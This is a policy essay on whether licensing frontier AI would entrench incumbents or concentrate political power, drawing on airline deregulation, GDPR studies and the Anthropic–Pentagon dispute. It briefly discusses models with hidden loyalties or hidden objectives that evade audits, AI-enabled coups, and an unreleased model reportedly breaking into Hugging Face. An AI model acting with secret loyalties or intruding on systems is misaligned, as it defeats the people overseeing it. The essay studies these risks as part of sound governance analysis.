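Neither the HHI nor airline profits would have revealed this harm. United had 19.9 percent of the market, American 14.2 percent and Delta 12.3 percent, so the national HHI can't have been above about 1,375, well below the 1,800 threshold. But a passenger on a particular route had far fewer airlines to choose from. Airlines also earned the lowest return on investment of the thirty largest American industries. Reformers at the Board thought that airlines unable to compete on fares were spending the money on frills. Licensing can therefore make customers pay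 more even if licence holders don't get rich.

The Board's certificates were true licences, but their main purpose differed from that of an AI safety licence. An applicant had to show both that it was fit to run an airline and that the public needed the new service, and the Board used the second requirement to protect existing airlines. Most proposals for AI would require only that a model be safe. Reformers in 1978 made the same distinction. The Senate's deregulation bill would have opened some routes each year to any airline that passed tests of fitness and finances. Broadcasting is also an imperfect comparison, because radio frequencies are scarce, whereas a safety authority could license every AI model that passed.

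An AI licence would become much more like the airline certificates if officials could consider whether the country needed another developer. They might do so for security reasons, for example because fewer developers are easier to guard. An applicant could then pass every safety test and still be refused.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets companies process personal data without first getting a licence from a regulator, but they have to follow its rules and risk a fine of up to 4 percent of their worldwide revenue if they don't. Studies of the law are useful evidence about compliance costs, though they can't show the effect of waiting for permission.

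Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store quarterly from 2016 to 2019. New apps often took a few quarters to appear in their data. This delay could have looked like a fall in entry, so they compared apps observed for equally long after launch.

More than a third of the apps on Google Play left when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entry fell by 47.2 percent. Few people used most of the apps that left. The loss of new apps was more serious, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently couldn't predict which apps would succeed, so the law prevented future successes along with failures. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law reduces consumer surplus by 32 percent in the long run,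 but this figure comes from a model of the market and leaves out some of the benefits of privacy.

A survey of 650 German app developers supports the explanation. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app it had already developed. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policies can't be the whole reason. The main weakness is the lack of a good control group, since the law covered any app that handled Europeans' data, wherever it came from. Entry also began to fall before the law took effect, which may have been because developers were preparing for it, but another cause is possible.

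We can't infer much about frontier AI from the size of these effects, because one person can make an app in a few weeks and a modest legal bill can make it unprofitable. The finding about unpredictability is more relevant. Few people in early 2023 would have predicted xAI's rapid rise, for example. If a licence stops ten start-ups, officials can't assume that all ten would have failed.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing to be a French user, and recorded which suppliers each site used. One week after the law took effect, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15 percent and market concentration had risen by 17 percent. Websites tended to keep their large suppliers, especially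 those owned by Google and Facebook.

That is a clear example of a regulation moving customers to large firms. But the index rose only from 146 to 171, so the market was still very fragmented. By the end of the year, overall use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels, but advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely, were still 6.3 percent more concentrated than before. The recovery may partly have happened because websites stopped worrying about enforcement, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they couldn't tell whether customers paid more.

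### Exempting small developers

Size thresholds are the most direct remedy for entrenchment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes them as a standard way to exempt some organisations from burdensome rules and encourage innovation. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the $20 million licence costs a developer at most 4 percent of its revenue.

A threshold based on computing power exempts cheap models at first, but covers more of them as computers improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore proposes a threshold that rises over time. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It was almost certainly too small for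 California's SB 1047 to have covered it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high enough figure would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards concentration. Such a threshold would protect small companies that adapt other developers' models, but not necessarily a start-up that could challenge the leading developers. A start-up that spends $2 billion a year of its investors' money on research and development and earns $100 million would need the licence under their threshold, but not under a revenue threshold of $500 million.

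A revenue threshold is therefore better for competition but worse for safety, because the start-up's $2 billion model could be just as dangerous as one from a company with more customers. A transparency law can excuse small developers from some paperwork and still serve its purpose, but if a licence exists to keep dangerous models off the market, an exemption based on revenue could let one through. A better solution would be to test every model above a certain level of ability, and either charge small developers less or have the government pay for the tests.

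Thresholds can also discourage growth. A developer with revenue of $499 million could owe $20 million a year if it earned another $1 million. It might delay a sale or move some of its business into another company to stay below the threshold, so the rules need to count affiliates. A fee that rises gradually with revenue would remove most of this incentive.

### How much a licence adds

Training costs already keep most companies out of the frontier market. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. That cost is projected to reach $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. Spending $20 million on compliance would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model, and training costs grow by that much in about a week. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an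 NPT for AI* also expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs.

This is a good reply to the claim that paperwork alone would create a monopoly at the frontier, but it is weaker for cheaper models. If a fixed computing threshold eventually covers a model that costs $5 million to train, the licence would cost four times as much as the training.

The reply also leaves out delay and refusal. Suppose the start-up spends $30 million a month and has just trained a $1 billion model. A three-month wait costs $90 million. A 20 percent chance of refusal costs another $200 million on average, if a refused model is worthless. With $20 million for compliance, the licence adds $310 million, or 31 percent of the cost of training. If the authority decides within a month and refuses only 2 percent of such models, the licence adds $70 million, or 7 percent. The figures are invented, but they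 show why the speed and predictability of decisions can matter more than the price of an audit.

A licence could also make it easier for new developers to find customers. A hospital may hesitate to buy from an unknown company because it can't judge whether the model is safe. If the company has passed the same test as Google, the hospital has one less reason to choose Google. The websites in Johnson and colleagues' study, by contrast, had to judge for themselves which suppliers complied. A licence would only have this benefit if customers trusted the test and the start-up could pass it before running out of money.

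For a well-funded developer, a fast and predictable safety licensing process would probably be a minor barrier next to the cost of chips and researchers. A slow or opaque process could be a serious one. Developers of open-weight models face the greatest risk, because being refused permission to publish could shut them out however cheaply they train. They also currently do the most to limit the prices of closed models.

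## What licensing does to political power

When an authority refuses to license a model for release, the developer can't sell it, but its staff can keep using it. Market shares may not change, even though a few people have a tool that nobody else has. Licensing can therefore have a large effect on political power, for better or worse, even when it has little effect on competition.

Licensing can change the power of developers over the public, the power of the licensing authority over developers, and the capability gap between insiders and everyone else. It can reduce one of these while increasing another. By threatening to revoke a licence, an authority can stop a developer from cutting off hospitals' access to its AI without a reason, which reduces the developer's power over the public. But an official could use the same threat to make the developer drop a lawsuit against the government.

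Even the effect on developers' power is mixed. Inspections and conditions restrain the companies that hold licences, but the cost and delay of getting a licence may reduce their number. If two of five developers leave the market, a ministry that wants to check one developer's model for hidden loyalties can turn to only two others instead of four. It will also find it harder to replace a developer that mistreats it.

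### How a release licence prolongs exclusive access

Suppose a developer finishes a model and would normally test it for 30 days before release. During that time, only its employees and a few invited testers can use the model. If a new law requires a licence for release and the authority takes another 90 days to grant one, those people have exclusive access for 120 days, four times as long.

The change may not show up in market data. The developer keeps selling its previous model, and if its rivals are also waiting for licences, customers have no reason to switch.

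Meanwhile, the developer can use the new model to help build the next one, look for flaws in other people's software or plan a lobbying campaign. This is most dangerous if only a few people have access and nobody reviews what they do.

Now suppose the licence also covers internal use. The developer applies on day 0, nobody may use the model until the authority approves it on day 90, and the developer then takes 30 days to prepare the release. The public still waits until day 120, but the developer has exclusive access for only 30 days, the same as without a licence. If the developer can prepare the release while waiting for approval, exclusive access may almost disappear.

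A licence for internal use is harder to enforce than a licence for release. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model without permission, but the authority needs inspectors or reliable logs to detect use on the developer's own computers. If security agencies receive the model for testing and can also use it for their own operations, the state has exclusive access instead of the company while the licence is pending. The law would have to restrict official testers to testing and require records of what they do.

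An authority can also shorten exclusive access by approving a limited release early. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models, cybersecurity and reactions from the Trump administration* reports that Anthropic did something similar without a licence on 9 June, when it launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with more safeguards, for broader use. The public then lacked only the abilities that the safeguards blocked. Those abilities, such as hacking, may matter most for power, but having a few hundred independent organisations with the full model is still a better check than having none.

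### Who has to wait

A wait can also change the gap between developers. Suppose the leader finishes a model on day 0 and a follower finishes an equally good one on day 90. The table shows when each could start using its model if the law required a 90-day wait before any use, including internal use.

| Who has to wait | Leader starts | Follower starts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Day 0 | Day 90 | 90 days |
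| The leader alone | Day 90 | Day 90 | None |
| Both | Day 90 | Day 180 | 90 days |
| The follower alone | Day 0 | Day 180 | 180 days |

A legislature is unlikely to name one company and order it to wait. But a rule that covers only models more capable than any existing model would make only the leader wait, because it would not cover a follower's model that merely matched the leader's. An exemption for established developers, or a fast track for companies that the authority already knows and trusts, could make only challengers wait.

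If the law restricts only release, these dates apply only to sales, so the leader could lose its whole commercial advantage and still be 90 days ahead in its own research. Even a ban on internal use might not close the gap permanently, since the leader could use the waiting period to build its next model with older tools.

Making every American developer wait equally long leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but it gives Chinese developers, who don't have to wait, time to catch up. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of that lead.

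Whether a smaller gap is good depends on the danger. If the danger is that an American chief executive could use a lead to take over the country, a second developer with an equal model reduces it, because defenders can use that model to find the same software flaws. If the danger is the Chinese army, an American official will see a smaller gap as a loss. To choose a sensible length for a wait, a government has to decide how much weight to give each danger.

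### What an authority can do to a developer

A licence gives officials leverage even if they never refuse one. In September 1972, while the Washington Post was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told aides that the Post would have problems renewing its television licences. A few months later, groups that included supporters of Nixon filed rival applications for the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both stations, but Katharine Graham, the Post's publisher, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* (1997) that defending them cost well over $1 million. The newspaper itself needed no licence, but it came under pressure through the company's television stations.

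An AI developer would be more exposed than the Post, because it would need permission for each new model and would lose money every week it waited. An official could punish it by not acting on its application. Under a power to block, the official has to issue an order, which the developer can challenge in court. For political power, this may be the most important difference between the two kinds of law.

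Governments can also put heavy pressure on developers without a licensing law, as the US Defense Department did to Anthropic in 2026. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

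Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

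A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally stop buying. Hegseth went further by invoking a 2018 procurement security law, which the legal blog Notice & Comment describes as rarely used. The designation also covers contractors, so a company that builds software for the department can't use Claude in that work.

Two federal courts have reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company and had denied it due process (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order*, 2026). Lin noted that the department kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. National security, she wrote, "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's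 Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in a separate case about a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). An earlier order in the same case weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

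By mid-October Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

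A licence would have made the department's position much stronger. Anthropic lost the department as a customer and some business with its contractors, but it could still sell to everyone else. If the government had also controlled a release licence, officials could have made "any lawful use" a condition of selling Claude to anyone. A licence could equally have supported Anthropic's position. If the law had required every licensed developer to prohibit mass surveillance, the department couldn't have avoided the limit by changing suppliers.

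Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law* argues that Americans who rely on Anthropic's limits have only its leaders' policy preferences to protect them. Those leaders can change their minds, and voters can't replace them. This is a good objection, and Congress could answer it by putting the limits into a statute, whether or not it also requires a licence.

The June export controls on Mythos and Fable were even more abrupt. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, and the firm suggests that other companies may also find negotiation quicker than litigation. That is sensible advice to a client, but if companies follow it, courts may never review many such orders.

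The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) saw the episode as an exercise of arbitrary power with few effective constraints, and as a reason for Congress to pass a framework for AI. A statute could make the government less arbitrary by setting the grounds for refusing a license, a deadline and a right of appeal. But it would also have to restrict the older powers. Otherwise an official who lost a licensing case could still send an export-control letter or declare the developer a supply-chain risk.

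### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to aircraft, which need safety tests before they can carry passengers. It proposes that independent evaluators test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks. Anthropic published a more detailed proposal with the essay, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026). Under it, a developer that had completed the tests and reports could release a model unless the government acted, so the framework is closer to a power to block than to a licence.

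By October, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would give the government a narrower power. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, after calling for a slowdown in September. The proposal would let the government block the training and internal use of models as well as their release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. A developer would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Under the last principle, pacing, the government would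 block models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes a law more likely, although Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coldly.

The table gives the likely effect of each proposal if the authority applies it honestly.

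| Proposal | Competition | Developers' power over the public | Government's power over developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory outside testing | Slightly weaker, because of fixed costs | Lower if the public can read the results | Slightly higher |
| Power to block release | Weaker if decisions are slow | Mixed, since the developer keeps the model | Much higher |
| Power to block training and internal use | Weaker if decisions are slow | Lower | Higher still |
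| Embedded evaluators | Little changed | Lower | Higher if they report to officials |
| Wait before use in AI research | Depends on who waits | Lower, because leads grow more slowly | Higher if officials can extend the wait |
| Pacing by capability thresholds | Could help followers or large safety teams | Lower | Higher, because officials must judge safety |

Embedded evaluators look like the best of these options for limiting the concentration of political power. They let more people see what a developer is doing with its strongest model without delaying its public release. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors. Embedding evaluators would also fix some of the problems METR had at Anthropic, where it could enter only by invitation. The remaining weakness is publication. Anthropic's June framework would let evaluators publish their concerns, but developers could still redact trade secrets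 and security details from their own reports, and the evaluator would have to say whether the redactions were appropriate.

Making a developer wait before using its model in AI research has a very different effect from requiring a licence to release it. In the earlier example, the developer could still sell its model on day 30, but its researchers couldn't use it to build a successor until day 60 or 90. The public would get the model before the model could help the developer extend its lead. The law would also have to stop rival developers from buying access and using the model for their own research during the wait.

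Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how much this wait would delay automation. In the group's model, the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. A few months would help a court or legislature in a crisis, but most laws take longer to write and pass. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one.

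But the wait limits only one use of the model, so a chief executive could still use it on day 1 to plan a political campaign or search for flaws in military software. Only a rule on all internal use, or evaluators who see the logs, would cover such uses.

Pacing could help or hurt the leading company's competitors. The leader reaches each capability threshold first, so it may have to stop while others catch up. But a leader with hundreds of safety researchers may pass quickly, while a smaller challenger is held at the same threshold. The authority also has to judge whether safety has improved enough. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, but it leaves less room for favouritism because officials would mostly count chips and hours.

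Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow a weaker version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks this wait is hopelessly short. If dangerous capabilities were six generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

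According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause is a sensible precaution, but it lengthens Anthropic's exclusive access just as a slow release licence does. From day 15, Anthropic's researchers can use a new model to build the next one while the public waits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. These voluntary steps are a good reason to ask, since Anthropic decides when each one ends.

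### Safeguards against political favouritism

Amodei recognised in June that a government could misuse a power to block. He wanted to restrict the power to the four risks and add protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In November he asked for a well-defined administrative process. Anthropic's June framework offers the most detail, though it presents the safeguards as options that legislators can combine:

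- Court enforcement. The agency has to sue to get a remedy. In an emergency it could get a temporary order, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- Limited discretion. The agency can't act on its own assessment of risk. It can act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.
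- Equal treatment. The agency has to hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and developers can ask a court for a fast review.

Suppose a president wants to punish a developer for refusing to monitor the opposition. Under these rules, the agency can't simply call the developer's model dangerous. It has to convince a judge that the developer committed a listed violation. The agency will probably lose if the evaluator has found no significant risk and a rival is selling an equally capable model.

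The president still has two ways to act against a disfavoured developer. One is the temporary order, because the delay costs the developer money even if it wins in court. The other is to have an agency disqualify the evaluator that cleared the developer's model. The framework suggests that the government might license evaluators, and it makes using an unqualified one a violation, so the agency could then block the model because no qualified evaluator had tested it. An independent body should therefore license the evaluators, and a court should be able to review its decisions too.

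Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He would still give the government the power to block a model, since he trusts the companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. That is a reasonable position on safety, but it makes the right of appeal more important, because it is hard to prove that an official rejected a model for political reasons when experts disagree about it in good faith.

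Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and agrees with both proposals in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. These rules reduce the value of a political favour. If a president's allies at the federal agency overlook a dangerous model, California can still act against it and its victims can still sue. The rules don't protect a developer that has made enemies, because each additional regulator could also turn against it.

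The four risks also omit the concentration of power, which is a larger gap. A model that secretly obeys the chief executive isn't out of control from the chief executive's point of view, and it may pass every test for biological weapons. Adding "threats to democracy" to the list would fill the gap, but a hostile official could apply that phrase to almost any developer. Requiring specific precautions that an inspector can verify would be safer.

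### Precautions against coups as licence conditions

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups recommends many precautions of this kind. It suggests that governments require them through procurement, regulation and legislation, so a licensing authority could make several of them conditions of a licence:

- Rules on use. The developer trains its models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone evade the company's security or insert a hidden loyalty. It logs internal use, and reviewers look for suspicious patterns. Several independent groups test whether the models really refuse.
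- Audits for hidden loyalties. Auditors examine the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the training code and the record of changes to it.
- Security against insiders. Even senior executives can't obtain a copy of the model without its safeguards.
- Shared access. The public gets the model's general planning and strategy abilities. If that is too dangerous, many employees, outside auditors, and both the executive and the legislature get them.
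- Several suppliers. The armed forces build their AI systems with models from independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through all of them.

Audits are of little use without deep access to the model. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective. A licence that required an audit but let the developer refuse access to the model's internals could therefore officially certify a corrupt model.

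Shared access is the best remedy for the harm that a slow release licence does. The authority could require the developer to give auditors and a technical office of the legislature access to the model from the day internal use begins. If the public release then slipped from day 30 to day 120, people outside both the company and the executive branch would still have the model throughout. They could use it to test public software and could check the developer's claims about the model. Each extra user adds a security risk, so the condition should name specific institutions and hold them to the same security standards as the developer.

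Rules on use are harder to write. Lawful lobbying and the early stages of a power grab can look much the same in a single conversation, and Forethought warns that some actions that help a coup may not be illegal. Requiring models to follow the law would not have settled the dispute over Claude either, since the department demanded the right to any lawful use. The licence would have to name some prohibited uses.

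### What a licence cannot reach

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI systems from several suppliers, which is mostly a rule for the buyer. A licensing authority can inspect every developer, but it can't stop an army from buying all its systems from one of them unless the law also binds the army. It also can't decide how many robots one officer commands. Forethought wants a rule that no single person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and only a legislature or the armed forces can adopt that rule.

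In his June essay, Amodei proposes several measures that would bind the state directly and do not require developers to be licensed. He would require autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, and would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He would also stop agencies from buying Americans' data from private companies for mass analysis. People facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's, which would close the capability gap where it could harm them most.

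A licence would offer little protection against a state that trains its own frontier model, because the government would be applying to itself and officials could keep the audit results secret. Licensing also can't reach foreign developers unless they sell in the country or depend on its chips.

Refusing a licence is also a weak remedy against a developer that already has a dangerous model. The authority can order the company not to use it, but the threat of an additional offence would do little to deter a chief executive planning a coup. To enforce the order, officials need to know which computers hold the model and be able to shut them down. The licence helps only if inspectors have been inside the company since before the model existed.

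Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes. It puts some hope in contract terms, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Claude dispute has since exposed a weakness in that argument. The Defense Department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could remove Claude and look for a supplier with fewer objections.

Forethought's other reason for hope is that many leaders would try to seize power only if they found an easy opportunity. Licence conditions could remove many such opportunities inside companies, where an executive who wants a secret copy of a model would have to deceive auditors, security staff and evaluators. The conditions would do less to restrain a president who can dismiss the head of the licensing authority.

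## Why arguments about one are applied to the other

The argument that licensing would reduce the number of AI developers from five to three is about the market. Concluding that those three could coerce anybody takes at least one more step. People on all sides of the debate tend to skip that step, often because they use the same word for both worries. Writing out the premises and the conclusion separately makes the missing step easier to see.

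### Baker's case against regulation

On 14 August 2026 Gavin Baker, who manages the hedge fund Atreides Management, said on the podcast *All-In* that people he trusted had told him Dario Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, also denied it, saying that Anthropic worried a great deal about concentrated economic power and that the world needed competition.

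Baker's written answer to Douglas was more careful than the rumour. The Chinese writer 瓦砾村夫 (2026) translates it in full in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应*. Baker accepts that AI could be dangerous and that Amodei warns about it in good faith. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. AI may be dangerous.
2. Society can use regulation to "concentrate it in the hands of a chosen few companies and politicians", or it can distribute AI widely.
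3. People who trusted absolute power to be benevolent have not ended up safe.
4. Society should therefore distribute AI widely.

Baker takes the third premise from Mark Zuckerberg, and he grants that the other side has reasonable arguments too.

The second premise is about who may supply AI, but the third is about absolute rulers. Three licensed developers that undercut each other and obey the courts are a concentrated industry, but not an absolute power. Baker mentions politicians, so he isn't thinking only of the market. He still needs to explain how a licence would free those companies or politicians from everyone who can now stop them.

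He makes a better argument in the same post, that as many AI systems as possible should exist so that they can check one another. His example is from July, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By his account, only an open-weight model could solve the problem. That is an argument about capability, because a defender with its own copy of a strong model doesn't need a developer's permission to use it. But the number of systems matters less than he suggests, because many weak models may not stop one that is far stronger.

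David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, summed up the disagreement by writing that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". The newsletter MTS Live answers that the United States treats firearms as too dangerous to centralize or distribute fully, since the government allows private gun ownership but restricts who can own which kinds.

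### Amodei's reply

Amodei replied on X on 15 August, calling Baker's two options "a false choice". He objected to a Silicon Valley shorthand in which "regulation = regulatory capture = concentration of power". He also rejected the opposite view, that regulation simply restrains companies and helps ordinary people. He argued that the effect depends on what the regulation contains.

In part of his reply, about competition, he says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. He cites California's SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million; the federal tests he favours, which would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones; and Anthropic's preferred version of pacing, which would slow the best models without holding back those catching up.

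These examples are a fair answer to the charge of entrenchment, though he overstates the first, since SB 53 still places some duties, though lighter ones, on small developers of frontier models. They don't address the charge about political power, because a rule can help start-ups and still let an official punish a developer for refusing a government contract.

Amodei's argument about institutions is more relevant. He writes that courts defend vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, even though they can seem stuffy and elitist. He thinks his critics underrate "the decentralizing power of objective and fair institutional processes". Objective and fair processes do have that power, so his argument depends on whether a licensing authority would be objective and fair.

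His own example is poor in this respect. In the same post he said he was very supportive of the federal testing the Trump administration was reportedly planning, although he had not yet seen the details, which were not public. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* objected that in a democracy the rules are public, and that outside experts could improve the framework and help check whether anyone was following it. The Foundation for American Innovation had filed freedom-of-information requests for the framework, and a group of Democratic senators had demanded access.

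Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, also tests Amodei's claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Removing state rules could reduce the burden on small developers as well as large ones, so the bill might pass Amodei's test for competition. But it would also have removed some of the other authorities that could act if the federal one failed. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

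Amodei also claims that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons unrelated to regulation, chiefly the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers spend more on computing. He adds that open-weight models only partly solve this, because they shift the advantage to whoever has the most chips. The scaling laws suggest that few organisations will be able to afford the best models, but not that anyone will have to obey those organisations. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) starts from the same trend towards larger data centres and asks who would rule Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", the company or the AI itself. It rightly leaves the question open, because the size of the data centre doesn't determine the answer.

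### From few providers to power over speech

Narayanan and Kapoor made one of the best-known cases against licensing in 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that it would concentrate the industry and that "the resulting concentration of power" would worsen several risks. Their argument about speech runs like this:

1. Under licensing, only a handful of companies could develop the best models.
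2. If most people use models from a few providers, those providers gain great power over which opinions count as acceptable, and their chatbots may influence what people think.
3. Licensing would therefore give a few companies more power over speech and opinion.

The second premise links the number of providers to what they can do to public debate. Their effect also depends on facts other than their number. Five providers that all refuse to discuss the same scandal would restrict debate more than two with opposite politics. It also matters whether users can notice a slant and switch. Even a very persuasive chatbot can influence its users but not coerce them, as long as they can disbelieve it and vote as they like.

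Narayanan and Kapoor also say that licensing would give AI companies more power in policy debates, because the companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who lack expertise. This is influence too, and a legislature can ask someone else for advice. That influence would become more serious if licensing meant that only licence holders had ever worked with a frontier model.

Their argument about hiring doesn't need the extra step. If many employers use the same AI tool, one flaw can shut an applicant out of all of them. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject her is about 0.03 percent. If they all use one tool that makes the same decision each time, the chance is 20 percent. This can happen even if nobody wants it or has any political ambition. It can also happen in a market with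 many sellers, since thousands of apps already ran on one model, GPT-3.5, when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

Their later work separates the two worries better. *AI as Normal Technology* objects to keeping AI in a few hands partly because of dependence, which follows much more directly from having few suppliers than control of speech does. The secret acceleration that they and the *AI 2027* team both fear could happen with any number of companies.

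Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, also opposed licensing in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. His argument starts from access to the models rather than the number of sellers. He argues that if the law confined the most powerful models to a few companies and the state, people with full access would gain a dangerous advantage over everyone else. He would regulate harmful uses of AI and leave development open. His conclusion follows more closely from his premises, because exclusive access is itself a source of political power. He still has to assume that the insiders would keep their lead and that nobody independent could use or inspect their models. A licence that required access for auditors and the legislature would weaken the second assumption.

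### Critics who distrust both sides

Some critics doubt both the companies and the government. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In a second post, which Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Amodei likewise wrote that ordinary people "don’t trust companies, governments, or the tech industry".

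Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, but describes the pacing plan Amodei published in September as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". One benefit is commercial, because Anthropic already does much of the testing and auditing that it wants the government to impose on its rivals.

Karpf's other reason is about who would control the evaluators. He expects them to work at desks inside Anthropic, which he has seen advertise entry-level jobs paying around $400,000. He thinks evaluators who earn a fifth of that will eventually apply to work there, and that the money to match it will come from funders with a deep stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn study, which answers part of his concern, but refusing payment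 doesn't make a better-paid job at Anthropic less tempting to evaluators.

Karpf's objections about competition and political power are independent. If every rival could do the tests as cheaply as Anthropic, the proposals would give Anthropic no commercial advantage, but the evaluators would be just as keen to work there. His remedy, evaluators backed by government power and heavy fines, would work only if the government were willing to use that power and used it fairly.

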